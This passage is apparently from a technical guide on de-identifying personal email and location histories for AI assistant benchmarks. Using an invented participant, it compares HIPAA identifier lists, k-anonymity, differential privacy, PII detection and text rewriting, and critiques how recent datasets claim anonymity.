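2. Places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover
3. Dates more precise than the year, and ages over 89
4. Telephone numbers
5. Fax numbers
6. Email addresses
7. Social security numbers
8. Medical record numbers
9. Health plan numbers
10. Account numbers
11. Certificate and licence numbers
12. Vehicle identifiers, including number plates
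13. Device identifiers
14. Web addresses
15. IP addresses
16. Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints
17. Full-face photographs and comparable images
18. Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

An organisation must remove all 18 types of identifier for the patient and for the patient's relatives, employers and household members. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) gives the example of a rural clinic with the only local case of a rare condition, which fails this second requirement even after removing all 18 types. HHS interprets "actual knowledge" narrowly, as clear and direct knowledge, so having read studies about re-identification does not count.

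Applying the list to Nora's mailbox removes her name, her husband's name, the animal hospital's name, her phone number and her home town. If an outsider then knows only that she lives in a state of six million people, the expected number of people who fit her description rises from 0.02 to about two. But the list also allows the builder to state her exact age. Since one person in 70 is 43 years old, stating her age lowers the expected number to about 0.4.

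Her sex, speciality, choir and way of writing also remain. Most of her correspondents' names remain too, because the list covers only relatives, employers and household members. HHS confirms that even the names of a patient's doctors may stay, unless the organisation knows they would identify the patient. This makes some sense for a hospital record, because the same doctor's name appears in thousands of files. But in a mailbox, the names of six friends from the choir would lead a reader to the choir, and from there to its only vet.

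The town may also remain in the text. In an example from HHS, a patient's notes mention "Newark, NJ" with no explanation. The hospital may leave the words in because they could refer to the patient's home, a previous clinic or a car accident. A mailbox contains many such mentions, and a reader who counts them can often guess which place is home.

The list also removes details that the benchmark may need. An assistant cannot find the hotel booked for the week after a conference if every date has been reduced to a year, and it cannot retrieve a page the user once visited if all web addresses are gone. The same regulation contains a shorter list of 16 types, called direct identifiers, for data that researchers may receive only under an agreement. That list leaves in dates, towns and ZIP codes, which keeps more of what the tasks need but gives an outsider more details that could be matched.

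d'Entremont and colleagues make the general point that fixed rules may protect some datasets too little and damage others unnecessarily. Sánchez and colleagues go further and argue that no catalogue drawn up in advance can cover everything that might identify someone in free text. Nora's choir supports them, since no sensible list of identifier types would include choirs. Even the last item on the HIPAA list does not cover it, because singing in a choir is not unique by itself.

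A fixed list is still useful because two people who apply it to the same mailbox will mostly remove the same things, and an auditor can check their work. An open-ended inventory depends on how much its makers notice and has no obvious stopping point. A builder can use the 18 types as a minimum, then add facts specific to the participant, reading messages in batches until a new batch adds no new kind of entry. Even then, an unread message may contain a fact that people in the participant's town would recognize.

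## Generalising dates, places and other structured fields

What identifies Nora most in her town is her occupation, and a builder can make a structured field like that less precise. Suppose the builder replaces "veterinary specialist" with "health professional", which describes one person in 25, and her town with a region of 2,000,000 people. The formula used for the inventory then gives

k = 2,000,000 × 1/2 × 1/14 × 1/25 ≈ 2,860

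women who fit. An outsider who also knows that she sings in a choir still has about 29 candidates instead of one.

These estimates are for the whole population and rely on shares that a builder often cannot find. Counting rows in one's own dataset is much easier, and k-anonymity, the best-known standard for structured data, works this way. In *k-Anonymity*, Sweeney (2002) applies the count to the released table because a rule that each released record must match k people in the outside world would require the data holder to know what other sources contain.

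### k-anonymity step by step

A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it occurs in at least k rows. In an invented example, eight women from Nora's region donate their accounts, and the builder wants to publish a short profile next to each history.

| Row | Original age, home and job | Released age, home and job | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Nora) | 43, Oldbridge, veterinary specialist | 40–44, northern region, health professional | Asthma |
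| 2 | 41, Oldbridge, dentist | 40–44, northern region, health professional | Diabetes |
| 3 | 44, Fenmouth, nurse | 40–44, northern region, health professional | Migraine |
| 4 | 42, Fenmouth, pharmacist | 40–44, northern region, health professional | Asthma |
| 5 | 31, Oldbridge, maths teacher | 30–34, northern region, teaching professional | Depression |
| 6 | 34, Fenmouth, primary teacher | 30–34, northern region, teaching professional | Depression |
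| 7 | 33, Carrowby, lecturer | 30–34, northern region, teaching professional | Depression |
| 8 | 78, Carrowby, retired lighthouse keeper | Row deleted | Gout |

The builder first picks the quasi-identifiers. These include age, home and job, because neighbours and colleagues know them. The diagnosis is what an outsider might want to find out, so the builder leaves it unchanged for now.

The builder then generalises ages to five-year bands, towns to the region and jobs to broad occupational groups. The lighthouse keeper still matches nobody. Including her would mean widening another group's age band to reach 78 and changing its occupation to "any", so it is better to suppress her row.

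The builder then counts the rows in each group. There are four health professionals and three teaching professionals, so k is 3. An outsider who knows a participant's age, home and job has at most a 1/k chance of picking the right row. The chance is one in three for the teachers and one in four for the health professionals, including Nora. d'Entremont and colleagues distinguish the maximum chance from the average over all records, which is 2/7 here, or 29%. The maximum matters more in a public release, where anyone can look for the easiest target.

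Generalising one field would have prevented a unique match in William Weld's case. According to Sweeney, three men on the Cambridge voter list would have matched his medical record if it had given his city instead of his ZIP code.

The bound holds only if the builder has listed every quasi-identifier. Sweeney states this as an assumption and acknowledges that people are easier to identify when it is false. The assumption is false for Nora, whose profile matches three others. The emails published with her profile mention Thursday rehearsals, and none of the other three women sings, so an outsider who reads both can identify her with certainty even though the table is 3-anonymous. Similarly, Sánchez and colleagues report that at least 1,000 signed-in users must share each combination of language, location and device in Google's search records, but this count leaves out the words of the query.

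### Groups that share a diagnosis

k-anonymity does not prevent attribute disclosure. All three teachers in the table have depression, so a neighbour who knows that the lecturer took part learns her diagnosis.

In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues call this a homogeneity attack and estimate how often it would work by chance. They imagine 60,000 rows in groups of five, with three equally common diagnoses unrelated to the quasi-identifiers. All five people would share a diagnosis in one group out of 81, or about 148 groups and 740 people. The number will be higher if a condition is more common at certain ages or in certain jobs.

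Background knowledge can have the same effect in a mixed group. The people in Nora's group have asthma, diabetes or migraines. A colleague who knows that she has neither diabetes nor migraines can conclude that she has asthma.

Machanavajjhala and colleagues propose a further requirement called l-diversity, under which each group must contain at least l "well-represented" values of the sensitive field. In its simplest form, this means l different values. The health professionals already have three, but the teachers have one. The builder could merge the two groups into seven women aged 30 to 44 who are "professionals" in the northern region. A neighbour's confidence that the lecturer has depression would fall from 100% to 43% (three in seven), but the profiles would contain almost no information about anyone's work.

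Counting distinct values ignores how frequent each value is and how similar the values are. A group whose diagnoses are gastritis, stomach ulcer and stomach cancer has three distinct values, but it still reveals that everyone in it has a stomach disease. *t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) addresses this with a stricter rule, which requires the distribution of sensitive values in each group to be within a distance t of their distribution in the whole table.

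A simple distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares in the group and in the whole table. Depression makes up 3/7 of the released table but all of the teachers' group, so that group's distance is 4/7, or 0.57. The health professionals' distance is 3/7, or 0.43. Both groups would fail a limit of 0.2, while the merged group would pass with a distance of zero because it is the whole table. A reader would still learn that three of the seven women have depression, since t-closeness only limits what a group reveals beyond the table as a whole.

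A benchmark builder can more simply leave the diagnosis out of the profile. Medical researchers can seldom do this because they need the diagnosis, but few assistant tasks require it. If Nora mentions the diagnosis in an email, however, it remains there, and none of the three rules covers it unless the builder first turns it into a field.

### Times and places

A benchmark question about Nora's location history might be "Where was I before the dentist?" On Tuesday 12 May 2026, her phone recorded her at the animal hospital until 12:30, at a bakery at 12:40 and at the dentist at 13:15, so the correct answer is the bakery.

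| Treatment | What the assistant receives | Can it still answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted dates | The same stops and clock times, on Friday 3 July | Yes |
| Relative days | The same stops and clock times, on "Day 40" | Yes |
| Dates without clock times | Three stops on 12 May | Only if the stops stay in order |
| Region codes | Three stops in the northern region | Only if the type of place remains |
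| Home and work removed | The bakery and the dentist | Yes, but not on days when she came from home or work |
| Added noise | Three points, each moved by a random distance | Only if the point still falls on the bakery |

To shift dates, the builder adds the same secret number of days to every date in a person's history. This preserves the order of events and the time between them. But a shift of 52 days turns Tuesdays into Fridays, which changes the correct answer to a question about which evening Nora rehearses. Shifting by whole weeks avoids this. The builder also has to shift the dates in the text. If a calendar entry has moved to July but an email about it still mentions 12 May, anyone can subtract one date from the other to find the shift, then recover every date in the history. "Merry Christmas" in a message dated February narrows the possible shifts to a range of a week or two.

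Relative days, which JARVIS-Bench uses, have the same weakness. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025) showed this in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* using a public dataset of 100,000 phone users in Japan, whose publisher had numbered the days from 0 to 74 and hidden the city. Commuting patterns separated working days from days off, and the regular weekends showed that Day 0 was a Sunday. Five other days, including one Tuesday, looked like public holidays. This pattern matched the Japanese holiday calendar from 2015 to 2024 at only one start date, 15 September 2019. The Tuesday was the holiday for the emperor's enthronement ceremony. Activity also fell sharply on Day 27, when Typhoon Hagibis made landfall.

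This attack used the combined movements of many people. One person's history gives weaker signals, since a quiet Tuesday could be a holiday or a sick day. But people mention holidays, storms and football results by name in their emails.

Using coarser units removes information that, unlike a shifted date, can't be restored by finding the offset. If only the date remains, the assistant can't tell whether Nora went to the bakery before or after the dentist. Numbering the stops within each day preserves their order and probably reveals much less than clock times do, but it doesn't help with questions about how long something took.

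The builder faces a similar choice with place names and coordinates. A region code makes the answer useless, but if the builder replaces the coordinates with a type of place, such as "bakery", the assistant can answer the question about the dentist, though not one about which bakery is closer to Nora's work.

Removing a city's name does not hide the city if the data still map many people's movements. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* (Pintér, 2024) found that the density of activity reveals a city's outline, and that larger map cells alone do not prevent this. Mishra and colleagues compared the Japanese data with population maps of ten cities, trying eight rotations and mirror images, and found that Nagoya matched almost perfectly. They then aligned the map cells, each about 500 metres wide, with real coordinates.

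Home and work are the two places that are easiest to look up, but it is better to delete only their coordinates and keep the stops, labelled "home" or "work". On many days, Nora goes to an appointment from one of them. If the builder has deleted that stop, the assistant may say she set out from the supermarket she visited the evening before. Cutting out a fixed circle around the home is risky, because trips that all begin and end at the edge of an empty circle show where its centre is.

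Adding noise moves each point by a random distance. In *Achieving k-anonymity privacy protection using generalization and suppression*, Sweeney notes that noise can make a person's record untrue while preserving statistics about the group. "Northern region" is vague but correct, whereas a noisy point may place Nora in the pharmacy next to the bakery. This is a serious drawback for a benchmark with fixed correct answers.

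Noise also protects a place less the more often someone goes there. If the phone records Nora's home on 100 nights and the builder adds fresh noise each time, the average of the points will typically be about ten times closer to her home than a single point. Mishra and colleagues added noise with a radius of one kilometre to the Japanese data and could still recognise Nagoya. Increasing the radius made their estimates of people's homes only somewhat worse. A builder can prevent averaging by using the same false position for every visit to a place, but the pattern of visits remains intact.

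### Home and work as a pair

Home and work deserve separate treatment because the pair identifies far more people than either place alone. Golle and Partridge measured this in *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, using census data on 103 million American workers. The Census Bureau had replaced real home locations with synthetic ones that preserved the overall commuting pattern.

For each worker, they counted how many people, including that worker, had the same home and work areas. With census blocks, which in cities are often single street blocks, the median was one, so the typical worker was unique. With census tracts, which have roughly as many residents as ZIP codes, the median was 21, but 5% of workers were still unique and 24% were in groups of five or fewer. With counties, the median was 34,980.

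People who cross a boundary on the way to work are in much smaller groups. Nearly everyone crosses a tract boundary, but only 43.5% work in a different county from the one they live in, so medians can mislead a builder who chooses counties. Most people would be safe if only their home and work counties were known, but the most exposed 1% were in groups of six or fewer. The builder could merge counties for those participants or exclude them from the dataset.

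In the Japanese data, where the cells are much smaller than a county, Mishra and colleagues found that 68% of people had a unique combination of home and work. Adding the place they visited most often after those two raised the share to 91%, and a further place raised it to 98%. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* cites another study in which the two most visited phone towers could identify up to 35% of users.

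Golle and Partridge also describe John Krumm's attempt to identify 172 people from two weeks of GPS data from their cars. He located their homes with a median error below 60 metres, but an online telephone directory gave him the correct name for only slightly more than 5% of them. The directory didn't list workplaces, but professional networking sites do, so someone could now use both home and workplace to narrow the candidates.

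### Why long histories stay unique

k-anonymity works on the eight profiles because each has three quasi-identifiers. In a location history, every stop is another one. About 29 women in the region fit Nora's generalised profile and sing in a choir. If one person in 100 visits a dentist on a given working day, the expected number who also went to one on 12 May is 0.3.

As a rough calculation, suppose the builder wants a history of 100 independent events to match at least five people in a region of 2,000,000, even if an outsider knows every event. If each event fits a share s of the population, then 2,000,000 × s¹⁰⁰ must be at least 5, so each event must be described coarsely enough to fit at least 88% of people. Very few of the things people ask an assistant about are that common. If the outsider knows only four events, s can be as low as 4%, but the builder doesn't know which four the outsider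 will learn, so every event must fit at least 4% of people.

Real events are not independent. Someone who is at work on Monday is usually there on Tuesday too, so the second day adds little identifying information. Measurements on real people are therefore more informative than this calculation.

The best-known results on the uniqueness of location histories come from *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, 2013), which used fifteen months of phone data on 1.5 million people. Each record gave the hour of a call or text message and the antenna that handled it. The researchers drew a few of these hour-and-antenna points at random from a person's history and checked whether anyone else's history contained them all. Four points were enough to single out 95% of people.

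They then merged neighbouring antennas and hours to test how much coarsening the data would reduce uniqueness. Uniqueness fell roughly as the 1/10 power of the resolution, so making the data ten times coarser lowers uniqueness by only about a fifth, and halving uniqueness requires data about a thousand times coarser. With data that coarse, the assistant would know roughly which part of the country Nora was in that week, but not whether she had been to the dentist.

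The share of people whom a few points single out varies between datasets. In *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, four points singled out nearly 75% of phone users in Shenzhen, and further points never raised this much above 80%. Many people there made few calls, so their histories contained little to match. Mishra and colleagues found that one point singled out 13% of people in their Japanese data, two points 97% and three points nearly everyone. Two points still singled out between 75% and 90% when an outsider knew the time only approximately. *Spatio-temporal techniques for user identification by means of GPS mobility data* reports that coarsening achieved a chosen k in some of the datasets tested, although two precise points identified nearly everyone.

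The proportion of people who are unique may also fall as the dataset grows. El Emam, who led the Montreal study of postcodes, estimated that only about 1% of people would be unique on four points in a much larger dataset of some 20 million.

In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) used three months of phone data on a million people to measure how uniqueness changes with sample size. With three location points per person, the share of people who were unique fell only from 98% among 100,000 people to 93% among a million. They also applied El Emam's method to a sample of 200,000 people, in which 86% were unique on two points. It predicted that 30% would be unique in the full million, but the true figure was about 70%. The method assumes that everyone who isn't unique matches exactly one other person,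 and they proved that this assumption always produces the lowest possible estimate.

For a country of 60 million, their model extrapolates that four points would make 93% of people unique. The lower bound they could prove is only 22%, rising to 87% with five points. The proof assumes that people move independently, so it does not account for couples who go everywhere together. Even so, El Emam's 1% looks far too low for location data.

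These estimates for whole countries matter more to a benchmark builder than the original 95%. If a volunteer's history is unique in a country of 60 million, an outsider who has four or five correct points can be confident of the match without knowing who took part.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy avoids the problem of guessing what an outsider knows. It is a property of the algorithm that produces a release, and not of the released data. An algorithm M satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data and any set S of possible outputs,

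Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

When ε is small, any given output is almost equally likely whether or not Nora takes part. If ε is 0.1, her participation can make an output at most about 10.5% more likely. This limit holds even if an outsider knows everything about her and everyone else in the dataset, so the builder doesn't need to list quasi-identifiers.

Counts are the simplest case. Suppose the builder wants to publish how many of 5,000 participants visited a dentist in May. Nora's data can change that number by at most one. For ε = 0.1, the algorithm adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε = 10, which changes the count by ten on average. The builder might publish 412 instead of 405, which still shows roughly how common dentist visits are but hides whether Nora made one.

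According to NIST, the US standards institute, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use differential privacy. Its guide, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), is meant to help organisations assess claims about differential privacy, including a vendor's promise that re-identification will be impossible. One thing to check is the privacy parameter ε. At ε = 10, one person's data can make a result 22,000 times more likely, so the guarantee is very weak.

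The same property makes differential privacy unsuitable for releasing a readable history. If the algorithm publishes Nora's mailbox, no finite ε satisfies the formula, because that output could not have appeared without her data. For a small ε, the algorithm would have to be almost as likely to publish the same messages if she had never taken part, so an assistant could not use them to answer questions about what she actually did.

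Randomising each entry separately doesn't avoid this. In a method called generalised randomised response, the builder keeps the true map cell with a certain probability and otherwise picks another at random. On a grid of 40,000 cells, as in the Japanese data, the probability of keeping the true cell is

e^ε / (e^ε + 39,999).

At ε = 1, only 0.007% of stops would be correct. Keeping half of them correct would require an ε of about 10.6 for each stop, and these values add up over successive stops.

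Geo-indistinguishability, the method behind the one-kilometre noise that Mishra and colleagues tested, asks for less. For any two places x₁ and x₂ at most a distance r apart, and any reported position y, it requires

Pr(y | x₁) / Pr(y | x₂) ≤ e^(εr).

Nearby places become hard to tell apart, while distant ones remain distinguishable. An outsider might learn that Nora was in her town but not which street she was on. The noise can therefore be much smaller, but the guarantee weakens with each additional point from the same history. Mishra and colleagues tested this method, randomised response and a third method that broke up the map. All three left much of the revealing structure in place at settings that kept the data useful, and protecting people well meant distorting the data badly.

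Differential privacy can still help a builder who invents the histories. The generated app records in LUNAR were least realistic about amounts of money when the model had no real material. A builder could publish differentially private statistics on what people spend on groceries, taxis or dentists, and give the model those instead of anyone's logs. The statistics need enough contributors to be accurate. If 405 of 5,000 people had been to the dentist, noise of about ten would hardly affect the count. At the same rate, only about 12 of LUNAR's 150 users would have been, so the noise would be almost as large as the count.

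## Masking and rewriting free text

A single email that mentions Nora's name, workplace or an unusual hobby can undo the protection of a generalised profile. To prevent that, a dataset builder has to find the identifying words, work out which refer to the same person, replace them and have someone check the result.

### Finding the identifying words

Search patterns can find identifiers that have a fixed format, such as email addresses, phone numbers and links. An email address, for example, is a run of characters, an @ sign and a domain name. The builder can also add a pattern for each unusual spelling in the inventory.

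Names follow no fixed pattern, so builders find them with named-entity recognition, software that labels the names of people, places and organisations. It typically marks each word as the start of a name, the continuation of one, or neither. The surrounding words help it distinguish the name in "Rose rang" from the plant in "a rose bush".

Recall is the share of identifying mentions that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are identifying. Low recall exposes people by leaving identifying details in the text, while low precision damages the benchmark by masking harmless details. For example, if the software masks "Mozart" in the choir's emails, the assistant can no longer tell which composer Nora is rehearsing.

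Most detectors score each possible identifier, and the dataset builder masks those that score above a chosen threshold. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares detectors of personally identifiable information (PII) at equal false-alarm rates on real chatbot conversations. With false alarms in at most 0.25% of conversations, three detectors found 95%, 67% and 68% of tax numbers in one comparison, and at least 95% in another. At that rate, only about 25 messages in a mailbox of 10,000 would be wrongly flagged. Because a reviewer can later restore a wrongly masked name such as "Mozart", a dataset builder can accept many more false alarms and should set a lower threshold.

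Many tools don't look for everything in a builder's inventory. *Fine-Tuning Over Architectural Complexity* (2026) points out that the standard test sets for entity recognition leave out financial identifiers and login credentials. *PIIBench* (2026) combines ten public datasets covering 48 types of identifier. Its main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

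A perfect detector scores 1. The best off-the-shelf tool, Microsoft's free detector Presidio, scored 0.14 and found nothing for most types of identifier. A tool scores zero on any type it has no label for, so the low score doesn't mean that Presidio misses most names. A builder should compare the tool's list of labels with the inventory before relying on it.

A high average can hide a serious gap (*REDACT*, 2026). *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) gives separate results for each type of identifier in hospital notes. A detector trained for Dutch medical text found all patient names and 99.9% of dates, but only 72.7% of the text describing someone's profession. OpenAI's general-purpose detector found none of the professions. The notes mentioned only 31 professions, so the profession figures are rough, but the gap matters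 for Nora because her occupation identifies her more than anything else in her profile.

### Linking mentions of the same person

Nora's friend Tom appears as "Tom Reid" in a message header, "Tom" in a greeting and "our best tenor" in an email to someone else. Recognizing that all three refer to one person is called coreference resolution. Email addresses are a good starting point because they connect a full name to every message from that account. Matching nicknames and descriptions to a person usually requires a language model or a human reader.

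Mistakes at this stage change the answers to benchmark questions. If the software splits Tom into two people, an assistant will undercount how often Nora met him. If it merges him with a plumber also called Tom, the assistant may report that the plumber sings tenor.

Linking also improves recall. Once the builder knows that "Tom" and "Reid" belong to a friend of Nora's, a plain text search can find mentions the detector missed, including in attachments and calendar entries.

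### One email, four treatments

On Monday 11 May 2026, Nora writes to Tom:

> Hi Tom, I can't make choir on Thursday. I'm repairing a spaniel's heart valve at Oldbridge Animal Hospital until late, and my bees have swarmed again. Could Priya sing my solo? Ring me on 0555 014 236 if not. Nora

The simplest treatment replaces each identifier with a blank:

> Hi [removed], I can't make choir on [removed]. I'm repairing a spaniel's heart valve at [removed] until late, and my bees have swarmed again. Could [removed] sing my solo? Ring me on [removed] if not. [removed]

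Stable placeholders give each person, place or date its own label, which stays the same throughout the history:

> Hi [Person 2], I can't make choir on [Date 1]. I'm repairing a spaniel's heart valve at [Workplace 1] until late, and my bees have swarmed again. Could [Person 3] sing my solo? Ring me on [Phone 1] if not. [Person 1]

Realistic substitutes are invented values of the same kind. Here the builder has also moved every date by seven whole weeks, so Thursday is still a Thursday:

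> Hi Martin, I can't make choir on Thursday. I'm repairing a spaniel's heart valve at Millford Animal Clinic until late, and my bees have swarmed again. Could Anjali sing my solo? Ring me on 0555 019 874 if not. Karen

Finally, a language model can rewrite the whole message:

> Hi Martin, I'm sorry, but work will keep me away from choir on Thursday, and I have a problem at home to sort out too. Could Anjali sing my solo? Let me know if that doesn't work. Karen

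The four versions give different answers to the same benchmark questions:

| Treatment | Who did I ask to sing my solo? | Which evening is choir? | Why couldn't I go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Priya | Thursday | An operation on a dog, and the bees |
| Blanks | No answer | No answer | Unchanged |
| Stable placeholders | Person 3 | No answer | Unchanged |
| Realistic substitutes | Anjali | Thursday | Unchanged |
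| Full rewriting | Anjali | Thursday | Work, and a problem at home |

Whichever method the builder chooses, the questions and answer key need the same changes as the emails. If "Priya" becomes "Anjali" in the emails but not in the key, the benchmark will mark the correct answer, "Anjali", as wrong.

Replacing identifiers with blanks suits tasks that don't depend on who is who, such as judging the tone of a message. A common variant uses a generic label for each type of identifier, which shows that a word was a name but not whose. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people, in which software had replaced identifiers with labels such as "PERSON" and "LOCATION". A language model rated 3.62% of the 179,057 masked conversations, or about 6,500, as a high or extreme privacy risk. These ratings do not show that anyone could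 identify the donors. They also reflect stigmatised health conditions, which a name detector is not designed to find.

Stable placeholders preserve relationships, but they can make a benchmark too easy. In a real mailbox, Priya might appear as "Priya", "Pri" or "P. Shah", and an assistant has to work out that these are the same person. If the dataset builder replaces every mention with "Person 3", the assistant no longer has to do this, because a plain text search will find them all.

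Substitutes can preserve this variation, for example by replacing "Pri" with "Anj". They also make names the detector missed harder to spot, because a leftover "Priya" stands out among numbered placeholders, but a reader can't easily tell that it is real among invented names. The builder must delete the list that matches real names to invented ones, or store it apart from the dataset. If Oldbridge, ten kilometres from the next town, is replaced with Millford, which is 100 kilometres from the next town, a question about travel time will have a different answer. An invented name may also belong to a real person, whom readers could mistake for the author.

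The first three treatments all leave in the heart valve and the bees, since neither is a name. Rewriting can remove them, but it may also change facts that the benchmark needs. *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about indirect expressions of distress, used language models to turn forum posts into chat messages, search queries and answers to a screening form. This was done to vary the setting, not to hide who wrote the posts, but the risk to the content is similar. Two of the researchers checked 270 rewrites and estimated that 10.1% of all rewrites failed to preserve how serious the original was. All three models had passed an automated check that allowed a failure rate of at most 5%. The two reviewers often disagreed about individual cases, so the 10.1% is uncertain, but the automated check may well have been too lenient.

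A builder who rewrites emails should therefore have someone answer every benchmark question using only the rewritten text, then compare the answers with the originals. In Nora's case, this would show that the question about her absence needs a new answer and that a question about her phone number can no longer be answered.

### Checking by hand and counting the misses

People miss identifiers too. In the hospital notes, two human annotators found 99.3% and 98.8% of dates, but only 73.8% and 47.8% of the text about professions. If their misses were independent, the two together would find 86% of that text, but they would probably find less because readers tend to overlook the same inconspicuous phrases. Part of the gap may come from disagreement about what counts as stating a profession.

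A small miss rate adds up over a long history. If a history contains n identifying mentions, and the whole process finds each one independently with probability r, the chance that none remains is

rⁿ.

If a tool with 97.6% recall catches or misses each mention of an identifier independently, it has a 0.976¹⁰⁰, or about 9%, chance of removing every identifier from a history with 100 mentions. That chance rises to 37% at 99% recall and 90% at 99.9%. A mailbox can easily contain 1,000 mentions, and at that length even 99.9% recall gives only a 37% chance.

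Real misses are correlated. A detector that doesn't recognise "Noz" as a nickname for Nora will probably miss it in every message. Suppose the 100 mentions consist of ten identifiers that each occur ten times, and the detector finds either all ten occurrences of an identifier or none. At 97.6% recall, the chance of a clean history rises from 9% to 0.976¹⁰, or 78%. The average is still 2.4 missed mentions per history, but they are concentrated in fewer histories. A nickname that appears ten times is also easier for an outsider to notice.

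Misses also cluster by type. Suppose 95 of the mentions are names and dates, which the detector finds 99.9% of the time, and five are references to Nora's job, which it finds 73% of the time. Its average recall is 98.6%, but the chance that it finds every mention is only about 19%. More than nine out of ten misses are references to her job. The builder should measure recall separately for each type of identifier and have reviewers spend most of their time on the types the detector finds least reliably.

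Some missed identifiers reveal more than others. A leftover "Tom" reveals little about Nora, but one mention of her full name is enough to identify her. Even if masking catches every listed identifier, her history can still identify her through details that aren't on the list, such as beekeeping.

### Masking in two recent datasets

CompanionBench tests how well chatbots provide emotional support. Of its 500 pairs of Chinese and English examples, 417 come from real conversations and 83 are invented. Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionBench*, list eight classes of operation that they applied to the real material, using fixed rules, language models and human editors. Nora's records illustrate most of them:

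| What they looked for | What they did | Effect on Nora's records |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Replaced them with roles | Tom becomes "the user's friend" |
| Locations | Substituted a comparable place | Oldbridge becomes another town of similar rank |
| Dates and times | Made them relative | "14 May" becomes "in three days" |
| Contact details | Removed them | The phone number disappears |
| Institutions, ID numbers and identifying combinations | Removed them | The animal hospital disappears, and perhaps the bees |
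| Traces of the original product | Removed them | Any name she gave her chatbot disappears |
| Exact ages | Replaced them with bands | 43 becomes 40–44 |
| Records of minors | Removed the whole record | None, since she is an adult |

Roles work well here because a chatbot offering support needs the fact that the user quarrelled with her mother, but not her mother's name. The benchmark also doesn't require looking up an employer or a phone number, so Liu and colleagues could remove these with little loss. A builder testing search in a mailbox would lose many more questions by removing them. "The user's friend" is also ambiguous in a history that mentions thirty friends.

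The fifth class matters most for Nora because it covers combinations of details as well as names. It is also the hardest to apply consistently, since someone has to notice that a choir, a dog's heart valve and a swarm of bees together identify a person.

Language models then rewrote the material, and people reviewed all 1,000 released examples and found no remaining identifiers. Liu and colleagues "claim no quantitative recall metric", which is appropriate because the result depends on how much the reviewers would have noticed. If they were as inconsistent about professions as the hospital annotators, some professions could remain in the text. The builders could have measured this by planting invented identifiers in a sample and counting how many the reviewers found.

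The second dataset, ReaLMem, is much closer to an account history. It contains 2,333 photographs and 175 videos from seven people, taken over more than six years in over 40 countries and regions. A language model turned these and the owners' notes into dialogues, keeping the real facts and times. The benchmark's questions include when the owner last ate at "[Restaurant B]" with "[Friend A]". Zhou, Yu and colleagues (*To Memories and Beyond*, 2026) blurred the faces that software detected and replaced names, precise locations and contact details with stable placeholders. They write that the placeholders "preserve referential consistency for analysis while preventing re-identification".

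The questions support the first half of that statement, since an assistant can follow Friend A from one dinner to the next. But the paper gives no evidence for the second half. Zhou and colleagues describe what they removed, but they don't report what share of the identifying details their masking caught, or any attempt to identify the seven participants.

Placeholders alone probably could not prevent re-identification in this dataset. As in JARVIS-Bench, a friend who knows that someone took part has few histories to search, in this case only seven. Blurring a face leaves the clothes, the living room and the view from the window visible. The builders also cannot have removed all the information embedded in the images, such as text in screenshots, because 260 of the 1,629 questions are about it. One example asks for the flight number in a booking confirmation. Together with the date, a flight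 number narrows the candidates to the passengers on one plane, and a second flight might leave only the owner and any travelling companions.

Zhou and colleagues will release the data only to researchers who sign a licence, which reduces the number of people who might try to identify the participants. But the licence does not make the claim about placeholders true. They could have written that they replaced names, precise locations and contact details, but had not tested whether anyone could still identify the participants.

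Tan and colleagues are more careful about VEILED-SH. They replaced names automatically, restored text that the software was known to have replaced by mistake, and then used word lists and patterns to search for remaining identifiers. They acknowledge that this "cannot guarantee de-identification". The forum posts otherwise keep their original wording, so someone could paste a sentence into a search engine and find the author's account. This risk is lower for a dataset built from emails, since most emails aren't online, but recipients still have the originals.

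### Rewriting until a model can no longer guess

Attribute inference means working out facts about a person from clues in a text. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, credit Staab and colleagues with showing in 2024 that language models can infer an author's location, occupation and income from ordinary writing. Until then, researchers mostly judged masking by comparing a tool's output with passages that people had marked, as in the English-only Text Anonymization Benchmark of 2022. A tool can do well on such a comparison and still leave in clues about a person, such as a mention of their spaniel.

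In 2025, Staab and colleagues turned the attack into a defence called adversarial anonymisation. One model guesses facts about the author and explains its reasoning. A second model, or the same one in another role, rewrites the text to remove the clues, and the first model guesses again. This repeats until no confident guess remains or for a fixed number of rounds.

The first guess from Nora's email would probably be that she is a vet, because she mentions repairing a spaniel's heart valve. The rewriting model might change that phrase to "I'm operating until late". The next guess might be that she is a surgeon or a theatre nurse, and the model would then change the text to "I'm working until late". *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) refines this procedure by also giving the rewriting model the words that contributed most to each guess.

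Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh compared several methods on invented online comments whose writers' age, sex, education, income, location, marital status, occupation and place of birth were known. They used 723 ordinary comments and 500 harder texts that revealed personal information through context. Another language model, GLM-5, tried to infer the attributes and scored how much of the meaning remained.

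| Treatment | Correct guesses, ordinary comments | Correct guesses, harder texts | Meaning kept, ordinary comments (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 78.1% | 1.00 |
| Masking with Microsoft's Azure tool | 61.0% | 73.4% | 0.94 |
| Paraphrasing | 53.8% | 70.7% | 0.85 |
| Adversarial anonymisation with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 45.4% | 0.76 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 37.9% | 0.61 |
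| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 33.2% | 0.42 |

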